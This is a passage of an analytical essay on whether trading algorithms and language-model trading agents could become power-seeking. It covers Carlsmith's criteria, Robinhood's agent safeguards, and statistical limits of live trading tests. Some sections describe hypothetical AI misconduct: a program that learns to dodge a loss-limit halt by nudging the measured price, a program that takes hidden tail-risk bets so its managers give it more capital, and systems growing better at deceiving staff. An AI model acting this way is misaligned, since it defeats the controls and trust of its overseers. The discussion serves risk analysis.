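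This is largely right as a description of the firms, neither of which could have grown so large without its trading programs. Jane Street refinanced its debt in August 2026 with a $14.6 billion bond issue, which helped it pay for technology and expand its trading strategies. Better technology can produce better forecasts, which bring in more profit and make it easier to borrow again. Citadel Securities now handles more than a third of American retail investors' share trades, so many people depend on it.

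The market also limits a firm and its trading program together less than it limits the program alone. When a strategy reaches its capacity, a program with a fixed set of actions can't use additional money, but a firm can hire researchers to find another strategy, enter a new market, or buy part of an AI company. The square-root law applies to each order the firm places, but not to spending such as hiring researchers.

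A trading program can make money without being a power-seeking agent, because the people at the firm hold almost all of the ability to redirect resources. If a large trading firm lost its programs, it would lose most of its trading income but would still own its cash and investments, and its staff could buy or write new software. The programs might continue to trade without the staff for a few hours or days, until a data feed changed or a limit needed raising, but they would not look for new staff or pay the electricity bill.

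The people also make the combination easier to control in some respects. A court can question a firm's executives, employees can object or resign, and a regulator can threaten the firm with a fine or the loss of its licence. Partners who disagree can split the money and leave. None of this guarantees good behaviour, since a rich firm can hire lawyers and lobbyists, and people who have accumulated power tend to resist losing it. Software can make the problem worse by letting a few hundred people earn what once took thousands, which leaves fewer colleagues who might refuse to go along. But societies already have laws and institutions for controlling companies and wealthy people.

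The objection is a good reason to think that a program with no power of its own can still affect who has power. Trading software has moved a great deal of money and influence to its owners. The objection is a weaker reason to worry that the software will act against them, because the strategy comes from their plans. This holds only while people do the planning. If a firm gradually let software decide which investments to make, when to borrow and what equipment to buy, its legal owners could stay the same while less and less of the strategy came from them.

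### Larger fortunes outside the market

Some people who discuss AI risk argue that trading was never a promising route to great power. They say the largest fortunes come from building companies that make something new, and that a very capable trader would soon want to start one. A program that can only place orders cannot do this, so it is limited to a less lucrative way of making money.

A trader who buys an underpriced share pushes its price up, and the opportunity disappears when the price is right. A company with a useful product, however, can often spend less to supply the millionth copy than the first, and its early customers may attract others. Medallion took more than three decades and some of the best forecasting in finance to make over $100 billion in profit, while the most valuable companies are worth trillions of dollars.

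Simons and Ken Griffin, the founder of Citadel Securities, complicate this contrast because they became billionaires through trading, but did so by building companies. They recruited researchers, raised capital and won customers, none of which their programs could have done by sending orders. Their careers support the argument if one credits their fortunes to the firms, but weaken it if one credits the trading.

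A trader can also share in a company's growth without building anything, by buying its shares and waiting. This weakens the link between trading and small profits, because an investor who correctly expects a share to double can push its price up much further while buying, and still profit, than one who expects a 0.2% gain. Jane Street's stake in the fund Situational Awareness quadrupled for a time, although Jane Street did not run the fund. A program that selected long-term investments well enough could in principle make its owner very rich with only ordinary buy orders.

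The wealth would still go to the owner. Shares usually carry votes, and a large enough holding can replace a company's directors or block a merger. The program that bought the shares cannot send a message to cast those votes. Its purchases could give its owner control of a company with factories, laboratories and thousands of employees, but the program would still only choose prices and quantities.

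## Why trading programs lack strategic awareness

The fifth candidate explanation is that a trading program does not represent money as a means to anything beyond the next trade. The other four would weaken if somebody gave the program more actions, looser limits or control over its profits. A program without strategic awareness might still do damage with this freedom, but it could not plan to gain power with it. A program can meet one of Carlsmith's three conditions and fail another, so it helps to apply all three to an execution algorithm, a market maker and a learned system that forecasts prices.

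### Whether trading is an advanced capability

Carlsmith does not list trading among the tasks that grant power, but there is a good case for adding it, because money can pay for most of the activities he lists and programs already beat people at market making. He also deliberately sets the bar low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers.

The case against adding it rests on his requirement that a system automate nearly all of the task. An execution algorithm automates nearly all the work of selling a block of shares, but even a perfect one would only save its client some money. People become powerful by running a trading business, which also involves finding data, testing ideas, raising capital, dividing money between strategies and replacing those that stop working. People still do much of this. In WTOP's *AI Stock Trading* (2026), Matthew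 Lyberg, who is responsible for AI at the asset manager Manulife, described AI as an accelerator and not an autonomous decision-maker. High-frequency firms leave far more of the individual decisions to programs, but their staff still choose and revise the strategies.

None of the three programs therefore has an advanced capability by itself. The forecaster comes closest, because the quality of its forecasts determines how much a strategy can earn. Since Carlsmith lets several systems count together, a firm could cross the threshold gradually by automating research, then dividing capital, then setting limits, without any single program having to look remarkable.

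### Planning inside a market

Carlsmith counts both AlphaGo and MuZero as planners. AlphaGo's designers gave it the rules of Go, whereas MuZero learns its own model of a game and uses it to choose moves. He also says that a planner doesn't need any particular range of possible actions, and that even a system that can only answer questions may qualify. A trading program can therefore be a planner even if it can take only a few kinds of action.

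Almgren and Chriss's selling program fits his description fairly well. Its model predicts the cost of each possible schedule and how uncertain that cost is, and the program uses the schedule with the best combination of the two. It is a simpler case than AlphaGo, with a tiny model and a formula in place of the search. The program that sold 75,000 E-mini contracts in May 2010 was more like a thermostat, because it sold at 9% of recent trading volume without comparing any outcomes.

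Avellaneda and Stoikov's market maker is a borderline case. Anyone who assumed that the program was maximizing its stated objective would predict its quotes correctly, which is enough by Carlsmith's standard, though one could also say that the two researchers did the planning on paper and the program merely follows their rule. The assumption that it maximizes its objective fits less well when the market changes. If customers suddenly became much more sensitive to price, a planner with a good model would revise its quotes, while the formula would keep using the old value of k until somebody changed it.

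A forecasting system only produces a number, so it doesn't plan by itself, however accurate it is, but it can be part of a system that does. Carlsmith imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. Together they pursue earnings, although no single system does. A forecaster connected to software that chooses the most profitable order is a much simpler example.

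Programs that learn a trading policy by trial and error are harder to classify. Carlsmith is unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, because it carries out long and flexible strategies without clearly representing their long-term consequences. The same doubt applies to Cheridito and Weiss's selling program. But some trading programs do plan, even if only about prices and holdings over minutes or days, so a lack of planning can't be the general reason trading programs don't seek power.

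### Two questions about power

Carlsmith says a strategically aware system could answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

Trading programs do represent a few facts about their own situation, such as the shares, cash and time they have left. In Avellaneda and Stoikov's example, the formula even gives the effect of a small change in the market maker's resources. With one share fewer at the start of trading, the market maker would centre its quotes 40 cents higher.

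None of these variables describes the computer that runs the program. An engineer could add one, such as the delay before an order reaches the exchange, and the program could then calculate that a shorter delay would bring more profit. But it would still contain no information about where faster computers come from, who pays for them or how to persuade that person. A price forecaster usually contains even less information about itself, because its owner uses it only to predict the market.

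The closest thing to a shutdown in these models is the client's deadline or the close of trading. Both programs calculate with this end time as a fixed number, so no calculation could show that a different order would postpone it. If an engineer planned to turn off the market maker at noon, its last quotes would be the same as if it were going to run all day.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about self-driving cars, which he counts as planners. As he understands them, they plan long-range routes using a rather impoverished model of the world, and make short-term predictions of behaviour on the road. He thinks neither is broad enough to answer the two questions. A trading program that schedules a sale over a day and predicts other orders over the next second is limited in much the same way.

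However, a learning program could come to avoid shutdowns without having a model of them. For example, a firm might halt a program for the day if it has lost more than $50,000, checking once a minute using the price of the last trade. The program holds 100,000 shares of a rarely traded stock that it bought at $20.00. If the last trade was at $19.49, its loss is $51,000 and the next check will halt it. If the program buys 100 shares at $19.52 just before the check, the measured loss falls to $48,000 and it can go on trading. If its training reward covers the whole day, trial and error could reinforce this habit.

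Nothing in the program's training would lead it to interfere with an engineer who reached for the kill switch. One would expect such interference if the program understood the limit and was protecting itself, as an observer might well conclude. The firm should still fix the problem, for example by valuing the shares at a price the program can't easily move. Learned collusion is similarly hard to interpret. Goldstein (2026) warned in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that lessons from studying people in financial markets may not extend to autonomous algorithms, whose intelligence seems to be of a different kind.

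### Good forecasts from narrow models

A program could predict prices better than experts without any concept of what a company is, partly because it can use the effects of an economic relationship without representing its causes. London Review of Books' *How to Make Money in Microseconds* gives an example from statistical arbitrage, in which traders bet that prices will return to their usual patterns. Because the price of oil affected three companies differently, the relative changes in their share prices normally followed a rough equation: Delta + ExxonMobil = Southwest Airlines.

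If Delta fell 2% and ExxonMobil rose 2%, the equation would predict no change in Southwest. If Southwest rose 0.5% instead, a program could sell it, buy the other two and wait for the gap to close. A person discovered or explained the relationship by thinking about oil and airlines, but the program needs only three prices and an addition. It would contain no information about aeroplanes burning fuel, or about being a program with an owner.

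Other programs predict the behaviour of traders in an equally narrow way. Some detect the pattern of orders that an algorithm leaves while making a large purchase, then buy the same shares before it can. This practice, called algo-sniffing, can be very profitable. The program needs to recognise the pattern and predict more buying, but it doesn't need to represent the pension fund behind the orders or its reason for buying.

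Larger learned models may find patterns that nobody can explain, and those patterns may be fragile. Hall described how researchers changed an image of a panda too slightly for people to notice, yet a neural network classified it as a gibbon. He asked whether a tiny change in market prices could switch a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way. Given that possibility, good average performance is not enough to infer that a model has broad understanding.

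A market model also has to include very little about the trader who uses it. For a program that accounts for a small part of the day's volume, almost the only relevant fact about its own presence is how much its orders move the price, which a single market impact term covers. Adding the program's hardware, its operators and their power to turn it off would make the model larger without improving its forecasts.

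When trading programs compete on speed, a larger model is a disadvantage because it takes longer to run. A neural network needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a forecast. On a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second, a model with a billion parameters would need at least 20 microseconds for the arithmetic alone, and usually much longer because the chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory. A rival that reacts within one microsecond would take the trade first. A model with 10,000 parameters needs only 20,000 operations, so it adds almost no delay.

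According to an essay in Berfrois, the data patterns that drive high-frequency trading are often surprisingly simple and commonly known in the industry. This simplicity is partly why the fastest programs can manage with small models. When everyone recognises the same pattern, the profit goes to whoever reacts first, and a deeper understanding of the economy helps little.

### The case that trading is a dangerous use of AI

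Some people who discuss AI risk nevertheless regard trading as one of the more likely sources of a dangerous system, because it seems likely to use the most advanced AI available and especially prone to failure.

Better forecasts bring in money immediately, which can pay for further improvements. Almost any event, from a drought to an election, can affect some price, so there is no obvious limit to how much knowledge is useful. The objective is also unusually easy to state, because a firm can reward a program for profit without specifying anything else that people value. Competition discourages firms from holding back a profitable system for more tests, and because trading firms are secretive, outsiders have little chance to find a problem first.

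*But how likely are we to create a dangerous paperclipper* quotes a passage saying that a trading algorithm can improve by becoming faster and by combining more sources of knowledge. The passage predicts that financial markets will quickly adopt most advances toward general AI, and that people will have little opportunity to vet every decision.

Within a single program, though, there is a tradeoff between speed and breadth of knowledge. One participant in the online debate argued that high-frequency trading was unlikely to use large learned models soon because it can't tolerate the delay. Longer-term trading can, but there a program has to compete with human traders who are among the best forecasters. Another participant answered that a large model could run slowly in the background and adjust the settings of a small, fast program, or even design it. This seems right, because the need for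 speed limits the size of the program that sends orders but not the size of the system that designs it.

Another argument in this debate is that a very capable trading program would start a company instead of trading. But a program that can only trade would have to communicate with people by moving share prices, which would require an extremely detailed model of the world. Long before it had such a model, it could probably raise its profit more easily by improving its ordinary forecasts. A sudden jump from trading to running companies is therefore unlikely for a program that can only send orders, but this reasoning no longer applies once the program can send email.

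The debate also raised a more unusual idea, that a system with a very simple core could gather resources by paying others to think for it. The example was Bitcoin, whose software rewards people called miners for running computers. Miners spend heavily on chips and electricity to earn the reward, and one participant imagined them buying weapons to protect the network. Another objected that the number of bitcoins is limited, so miners will eventually earn only what users will pay for transactions. The reply was that other cryptocurrencies may lack that safeguard.

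*Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes the extreme version, in which economic activity drifts away from human control until no connection remains. Trading software already attracts resources in a milder way, since its profits give firms a reason to buy more computers for it. But the strategic awareness belongs to the people buying the computers, and they can stop. Bitcoin therefore shows that software can attract resources without strategic awareness, but it isn't evidence that such software would defend those resources against the people who supply them.

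### When every investment looks profitable

In another online exchange, one participant argued that a trading company could build a dangerous system without seeing a financial reason to stop. The company can protect itself from ordinary failures by letting its AI control only part of its money. Each improvement may then look like a good investment until a catastrophe happens.

Suppose a firm with $10 billion in capital lets a system trade $100 million. If an upgrade costs $20 million and adds $30 million of expected profit, the firm has a reason to buy it, and then to buy the next one on similar terms. The most the firm can ordinarily lose from the system's trades is 1% of its capital. But the cap limits only trading losses. It would not show whether the system was getting better at deceiving the staff or breaking into other computers.

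The other participant doubted that a trading system could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In their view, the scenario needs a nearly all-knowing system and researchers who misjudge it so badly that they think the possible damage is limited. The reply was that the argument is about the company's incentives, which could stay the same whatever the researchers believe.

Both points are fair, but they concern different steps of the argument. Profit and loss can be a poor warning sign, because a system can become more dangerous and more profitable at the same time. But the example assumes that the upgrades produce dangerous abilities, which the sceptic doubted. If each upgrade only makes the system better at recognising patterns in the order book, a thousand of them might never produce a program that could deceive anyone. The disagreement is therefore about whether pursuing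 profit leads firms to build broader models.

### Whether profit rewards broader models

Trading firms have a strong incentive to improve their forecasts. Under the cube rule, raising a strategy's edge from 0.20% to 0.22% would raise its maximum profit by about a third. A firm that earns $750 million a year from such strategies would gain roughly $250 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of data and computers.

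How far ahead the program forecasts largely determines whether the improvement requires broad knowledge. American exchanges are open for 23,400 seconds on a normal day, so a single stock provides nearly six million one-second price changes a year. A narrow model can learn a great deal from so many examples. A program that forecasts a year ahead gets only one non-overlapping example per stock each year, and the economy may have changed before it gets the next. Knowledge about companies, technology and politics can make up for this shortage of price data.

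This fits Carlsmith's general view that planning is especially useful in complex, new environments that allow little trial and error. He also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that people really want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than excellent advice on which stock to buy. If Branwen is right, firms will keep connecting forecasters to systems that act, because advice leaves some of the work to people.

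This prediction is uncertain. Carlsmith thinks claims of the form "people use this ability for the task, so AI will need it too" have a poor record. Automated driving, for instance, has needed less general understanding than many people might have expected. Specialised systems can be cheaper and easier to test. Broad knowledge also brings no trading profit if other traders have the same knowledge and prices already reflect it. And people can still get some information that a program can't learn from prices, such as what a supplier tells them in private.

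*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* argues that many people will prefer agents whose actions are limited, so that a faulty one can't lose all their digital resources. An agent of roughly human ability that cares only about the quality of its assigned work may perform just as well as one with broader aims. According to the essay, this protection will probably weaken as AI becomes more capable and even responsible people give it wider authority.

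Trading has already helped to produce one developer of very broad models. Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese algorithmic hedge fund High-Flyer, started the AI company DeepSeek in 2023, and its language models became famous worldwide in January 2025. This is good evidence that a trading firm's money, computers and staff can lead to general AI. It is weaker evidence that trading itself rewards such breadth, because DeepSeek is a separate company and offers its models for general use.

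### When a model would include the trader

In a 2016 talk, *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, the computer scientist Michael Wellman ranked the possible behaviour of an arbitrage program on four levels, from passive to aggressive. The right-hand column gives the least that a program would probably have to represent to plan behaviour at each level.

| Wellman's level | What the program would have to represent |
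|---|---|
| Searching for existing price gaps | Prices and trading costs |
| Moving the market to widen a gap, for example by spoofing | How other traders react to its orders |
| Creating new gaps, for example with new financial products or by fragmenting a market | The people and institutions that create products and markets |
| Malicious subversion of markets | How markets can fail, and what it would gain from the failure |

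Wellman and Rajan (2017), in *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents*, expected more competent trading agents to become able to take initiative at wider levels. Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* also warns that systems with more general abilities may learn to make money in dangerous ways their programmers never intended.

Spoofing is the first level at which a trading program's model includes the trader, but only as a source of orders. To spoof, a program has to predict how others will react to a large sell order, but it doesn't have to represent the computer that sent the order or the person who can turn that computer off. Pursuing profit could therefore lead a program well into market manipulation before it had any reason to model its operators.

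That reason might come from the way firms divide their capital, since many give more money to strategies with good records. A program whose objective covered several years could score better by looking reliable now and trading larger amounts later. Suppose it can make a bet with a 99% chance of winning $10,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1.5 million. The bet loses $5,100 on average, but there is an 82% chance of winning 20 times in a row. A program that understood how its managers judge it might make such bets to get more capital, as a dishonest human trader might.

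This would be a limited form of strategic awareness, because it involves planning to gain resources from people. Ordinary training is unlikely to teach it. The simulators described earlier contain no managers, their rewards end with the order or the trading period, and real decisions about capital are too rare for a program to learn much by trial and error. The program would have to learn about managers, budgets and incentives from somewhere else.

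A program that reads financial news could pick up some of this knowledge. It might learn that trading firms close losing strategies, and might read about its owner. To count as strategically aware, it would also have to represent that the owner's decisions affect its future trading, and use this when choosing what to do. It would learn that connection slowly from price data, if at all. It could learn much more from text, and Carlsmith points out that training a system on huge amounts of internet text seems a poor way to keep it from understanding its strategic situation.

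## How language-model trading agents work and how well they trade

A language-model trading agent is a large language model connected to market data and a brokerage account so that it can research trades, decide which to make and place the orders. Because the models have learned from text, these agents draw on far more knowledge than earlier trading programs did. But the channel for their orders is almost as restricted as it was for those programs, and published tests do not show that the extra knowledge makes the agents profitable.

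### From an instruction to an order

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes more text, which may include another request.

Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into an agent's account and tells it to keep about half the money in chip makers, and to cut back if demand for chips looks weak. One pass through the loop might go like this:

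1. The software gives the model the instruction, a description of each tool, and notes saved from earlier sessions.
2. The model requests the account's holdings. The reply lists $2,900 of chip makers' shares and $2,100 in cash.
3. It requests current prices and searches the news, where it finds that a large buyer of chips has reduced its orders.
4. It writes out its reasoning. The shares make up 58% of the account, which is above the target, and the news points to weaker demand. It settles on 45%, which means selling $650 of shares, or ten shares at $65.
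5. It requests a simulation of the order, which returns any warnings.
6. It sends the order, after the customer's approval if the account requires it.
7. It checks whether the sale went through and saves a note of what it did and why.

The fourth step differs most from an ordinary trading program. The customer never mentioned 45% or said that reduced orders from one buyer count as weak demand. The model supplied both from general knowledge, and it might choose 40% if run again on the same facts. The customer can check the written reasoning, though it may not fully explain what led the model to the trade.

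This loop doesn't change the model itself, so the agent carries only its saved notes into the next session. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the broker's own agent before its release, describes a memory drawn from the user's account, holdings and earlier conversations. This memory influences later trades, and testers could ask the agent to show or correct it.

| | Program that only places orders | Language-model trading agent |
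|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Numbers, such as a quantity, a deadline and a level of risk aversion | Ordinary sentences |
| Inputs | Mostly prices, orders and its own holdings | The same kinds of data, plus news, company reports and social media |
| How it decides | A formula or a learned policy | Written reasoning, which can vary from run to run |
| Memory | A few variables | Notes about the customer, the account and past decisions |
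| Outputs | Messages that place, change or cancel orders | Text, including requests to any tool it has |
| Typical time per decision | Microseconds to seconds | Seconds to minutes |

The last two rows matter most for comparing action spaces. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten brokerage tools in June 2026. Seven look up information such as prices, holdings and past orders, and one simulates an order. Only the remaining two, which place and cancel orders, change anything in the account. Through the broker, the agent could therefore do nothing that the programs sending messages to Nasdaq can't do, and it had fewer options because it could only buy shares and sell those it owned.

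However, an outside agent may run on a platform that lets it browse the web or run commands on a computer in addition to using the brokerage tools, and the broker does not control those other tools.

### Robinhood's agents and their limits

Robinhood opened its accounts to outside agents on May 27, 2026. According to Robinhood (2026), a customer can connect an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. At first, agents could trade only shares. On the same day, the company introduced a credit card that agents can use, with a separate spending limit.

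Connecting an outside agent to Robinhood takes some technical confidence. On September 29, the company announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside its app and need only a name, an account and a choice of model. For *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) watched a demonstration that offered two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. He reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access to the agents that week, but the company's announcement said only that they would reach eligible American customers "soon".

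In that announcement, Robinhood (2026) said that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Nearly all of these uses must be requests for prices and other information, although Roberts described them as transactions. By mid-November, Finder, a financial comparison site, was reporting about 200,000 accounts and a little over $1.6 billion of trading in total. Even if agents had done all of that trading before the end of September, it would average well under a dollar per tool use.

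The $1.6 billion in trades averages about $8,000 per account over several months. The total is roughly 0.15% of the value of American shares traded on a single average day in 2025. Many of these customers are probably experimenting with small sums.

The broker limits its agents in several ways, each of which leaves something open.

| Limit | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The agent can trade only with money the customer has put there | An outside agent can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's accounts |
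| Approval of each trade | The customer confirms an order before the agent sends it | Customers can turn it off, and in November some outside agents still lacked it |
| Permitted trades | Shares, options and cryptocurrencies, but no futures and no transfers of cryptocurrency | The list has grown since May and may grow further |
| Notifications and a disconnect button | The customer sees each trade and can cut the agent off | The customer learns of a trade only after it has happened |

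The separate account is the strongest of these limits because it works whether or not the customer is paying attention. A firm applies the same idea when it lets an AI system trade $100 million of its $10 billion. A customer who deposits $500 can normally lose no more than $500, however badly the agent misreads the news. That cap doesn't hold if the account allows borrowing, and the testers' terms included a warning that an agent account with margin could lose more than the customer had put in.

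The separation restricts trading but not access to information. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that a connected outside agent can read details of all the customer's accounts, including account numbers. Once this data reaches the company that runs the model, Robinhood no longer controls it.

### Approvals and repeating instructions

Built-in agents ask for approval of each trade unless the customer changes the setting. Whether an outside agent asks depends more on the customer's instructions, and one told not to ask can place orders without confirmation.

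Approval will become harder to maintain if customers start using Loops, a planned feature that turns a strategy into a standing instruction. Robinhood's examples include checking the market every morning and looking for opportunities while the customer sleeps. Loops had apparently not launched by mid-November 2026. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed the feature as coming soon at the end of October, and so did Finder about two weeks later.

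The employee test gives some idea of how they might work. Testers could create automations that ran as often as once a minute, or 390 times in a normal trading day. With approvals on, the customer would have to approve each trade, so an overnight strategy could do research but could not trade until morning. With approvals off, an automation could keep trading until someone paused or deleted it, and pausing it would not cancel orders it had already sent. Customers who want the full benefit of an automation therefore have a reason to turn approvals off, even though approvals would let them catch its mistakes one at a time.

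Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a similar point in June 2026. According to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, she said that human review of each action is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading, and that the Bank was considering kill switches and circuit breakers instead. Those controls would not replace customer approval. A customer who reads an order can reject it if the agent misunderstood the instruction, whereas a circuit breaker would trigger only after a large price move, which a mistaken $650 sale would not cause.

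A spending cap is a better substitute at this scale. Roberts reported that customers can also limit how much the built-in agent trades at a time. But if an automation may trade $50 per run and a fault makes it run every minute, it could still trade $19,500 in a trading day, if the account had enough money or kept selling and rebuying. A limit on the daily total would prevent this, just as a limit on the total stops order-splitting at a large firm.

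Robinhood makes customers responsible for everything their agents do and says it does not supervise or audit outside agents. Roberts thinks it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong. According to Finder, a group of House Democrats asked the SEC in June how it oversees trading by AI agents. Customers can also connect outside agents at eToro, Public and Coinbase, and Webull's agents can trade futures, which Robinhood's cannot yet do.

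### Tests on live markets

Researchers usually test a trading strategy on past prices, but this works badly for language models. The training data of a model trained in 2025 probably includes which shares did well in 2023. If the model buys those shares in a test that replays 2023, nobody can tell whether it made a good forecast or reproduced the answer from its training data. Two groups therefore tested agents on live prices and news, although with simulated money.

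*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 days in two markets. The first consisted of cash and shares in 15 large American companies, including Apple, Nvidia, Walmart and Exxon Mobil. The second consisted of ten contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on questions such as whether the United States would have a recession in 2025. A Polymarket contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. An agent that correctly put the chance at 40% and bought at that price would gain an average of 10 cents per contract.

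At each step, the agent received its holdings, current prices and summaries of recent news. It used tools and a memory to decide what percentage of its money to put in each share or contract. These percentages had to add up to 100 and could not be negative, so the agent could not sell short. Cheridito and Weiss's selling program also chose a list of fractions, but this agent divided a whole portfolio and could use the news.

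Yu and colleagues found that the models had distinct investing styles and that some used new information effectively. They also found that models with high scores on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's preferences between their answers, did not necessarily trade better. The simulation's equations made the generous assumption that an agent could rearrange its whole portfolio at the current price for free, however often it traded.

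*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four agent designs over two months in a test called Agent Market Arena, using five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The simplest design, InvestorAgent, was a single agent with a memory of its past decisions. Two others divided the work among several agents with different roles, such as news analyst and risk manager. Once a day, each agent chose whether to buy, sell or hold each of four assets: Tesla shares, shares in the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether.

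The best-known result from the test is InvestorAgent's Sharpe ratio of 6.47 when trading Tesla with GPT-4.1, compared with 6.00 for buying and holding the stock. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return divided by its volatility, usually measured over a year, so a higher ratio means more return for the same risk. The table gives InvestorAgent's results with three of the models.

| | Tesla return | Tesla Sharpe ratio | BioMarin return | Bitcoin return |
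|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 46.9% | 6.00 | −6.9% | 0.7% |
| With GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 6.47 | 3.8% | −3.3% |
| With GPT-4o | 33.0% | 5.37 | −5.3% | −1.2% |
| With Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.6% | 1.60 | −13.9% | −2.8% |

InvestorAgent earned more than buy-and-hold in only two of these nine cases, both on BioMarin. In the celebrated Tesla result, it earned less than buy-and-hold, but its largest fall was 4.4%, compared with 6.3% for the share.

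Qian and colleagues concluded that the agents showed genuine reasoning ability, and that an agent's design mattered more than its underlying model. The results above fit the second conclusion rather poorly, since changing only the model moved the Tesla return from 10.6% to 40.8%. Other designs did better on other assets. DeepFundAgent, for example, reached a Sharpe ratio of 2.45 on Bitcoin, compared with 0.28 for buy-and-hold.

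The test's published formula for returns assigns a zero return to any day on which an agent chooses to hold, although holding is supposed to leave its position unchanged. Under this formula, an agent that bought Tesla and then held it for a week would get no credit for that week's gains.

### How many days a test would need

Suppose a skilled agent gains an average of 0.05% a day, and its returns typically vary by 0.8% from day to day. Over a year of 252 trading days, the average gains add up to 12.6%. The random variation grows only with the square root of time, because good and bad days partly cancel, so it comes to 0.8% × √252, or 12.7%. Dividing the gain by the variation gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1, which would be a good long-term record for a fund.

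In a 50-day test, the same agent would gain 2.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7%, so it would lose money about one time in three. An agent with the same volatility but no skill would beat it about 38% of the time.

A common standard for ruling out luck is that the average return be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. For an agent whose true annual Sharpe ratio is S, the expected result reaches that standard after

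days = 252 × (1.96/S)²

An agent with this much skill would still fail the test half the time, because its results could fall on either side of the average. Replacing 1.96 with 2.80 gives the number of days needed for an 80% chance of passing.

| True Sharpe ratio | Trading days for a 50% chance of passing | Trading days for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,872 (about 15 years) | 7,903 (about 31 years) |
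| 1 | 968 (about 4 years) | 1,976 (about 8 years) |
| 2 | 242 (about 1 year) | 494 (about 2 years) |
| 3 | 108 | 220 |
| 6 | 27 | 55 |

The calculation assumes that the agent's skill is constant and that one day's return doesn't affect the next. These assumptions don't fully hold in real markets, so the test generally needs to be longer.

As the bottom row shows, two months is enough to establish a Sharpe ratio of about 6, like InvestorAgent's, but not that the agent did better than buying and holding Tesla. Holding Tesla also had a ratio of about 6, because the share happened to rise by almost half, and the two ratios differed by only 0.47. If the agent's daily returns had a correlation of 0.8 with Tesla's, a lasting difference of this size would need about 1,750 trading days, or seven years, for a 50% chance of passing the test.

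InvestorAgent's returns with GPT-4.1 were about 16% less volatile than Tesla's, roughly what one would expect from an agent that held Tesla shares on only two days out of three. By a rough calculation, about one in eight agents that chose those days at random would have matched or beaten InvestorAgent's Sharpe ratio. Four designs, five models and four assets allow up to 80 combinations, so a few results this good would be unsurprising even if none of the agents had any skill.

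The same problem applies to LiveTradeBench, which tested 21 models. If none of them had any skill and their luck were independent, we would expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 after 50 trading days. The true figure is lower because the models chose from the same 15 shares, so their luck was not independent. Even so, coming first is weak evidence of a model's skill.

Noise also weakens the finding that chatbot rankings do not predict trading results. Suppose the models' true Sharpe ratios typically differed from the average by 0.5. If each model's luck were independent, 50 days of trading would add random differences of about 2.2. Even if the ranking matched trading skill perfectly, its correlation with the results would be only about 0.2, which is hard to tell from zero with 21 models. A real relationship would be easier to see if the models shared some of their luck, but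 the test is still too short to rule one out.

High-frequency firms have less trouble with this because thousands of small, fairly independent trades a day provide evidence faster than an agent's single daily decision. A four-year test is also impractical when developers replace their models within months. The published results from both tests come from models of 2024 and 2025, and a year later Robinhood's customers were already choosing between much newer ones. Researchers might learn more by testing an agent on hundreds of assets at once, which would supply more independent decisions in the same time, though shares tend to move together.

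### What customers can expect to earn

The newer models are much better at long research tasks, so the 2025 tests probably understate how well a current agent can analyse a company. Better analysis may not bring in more money, because prices may already reflect what the analysis finds. Robinhood has published figures on accounts, tool use and trading volume, but not on whether customers gained or lost.

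Most people who actively trade individual shares lose money or do worse than the market, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026). An agent that carries out its owner's ideas will tend to reproduce those results. It could improve them by warning an owner who has put everything into one industry, or worsen them by removing the effort that discourages impulsive trades.

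Costs also take a large share of small accounts. Robinhood planned to sell extra data and tools from outside companies for its agents to use, mostly at $5 to $10 a month, with one at $30. A $10 subscription costs $120 a year, which is 12% of a $1,000 account and 1.2% of a $10,000 account. Customers also pay to use the model, except for GPT-6 Luna, which was to be free until the end of 2026. Executives told Roberts that this cost would be negligible for most transactions, but an agent that researches all night would cost far more.

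One of the planned subscriptions is for satellite images. In 2019, such images were the kind of input that a quantitative trader might mention as an advantage. If anyone can buy them for $10 a month and have one of a few popular models interpret them, many agents will reach the same forecast, and the earlier competition table shows how little profit is left when a hundred traders share one. (What happens to prices when they all act on it is a separate problem.)

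Market impact hardly affects these customers because their orders are small. Under the square-root law, a $10,000 order in the stock from the earlier example would cost about 63 cents in market impact. An agent with a real edge could therefore keep reinvesting a small account for years before the size of its trades began to reduce its returns. At this scale, the lack of a proven edge keeps the agents from getting rich. Better models could change that, though the square-root law would still limit large orders.

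### Professional traders and their employers

*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that many professional traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders have an interest in believing this, but their reasons are sensible. For example, a fund that wants to sell a large block of bonds often has to find a dealer willing to take it, and the dealer will want to know whether the fund has more to sell.

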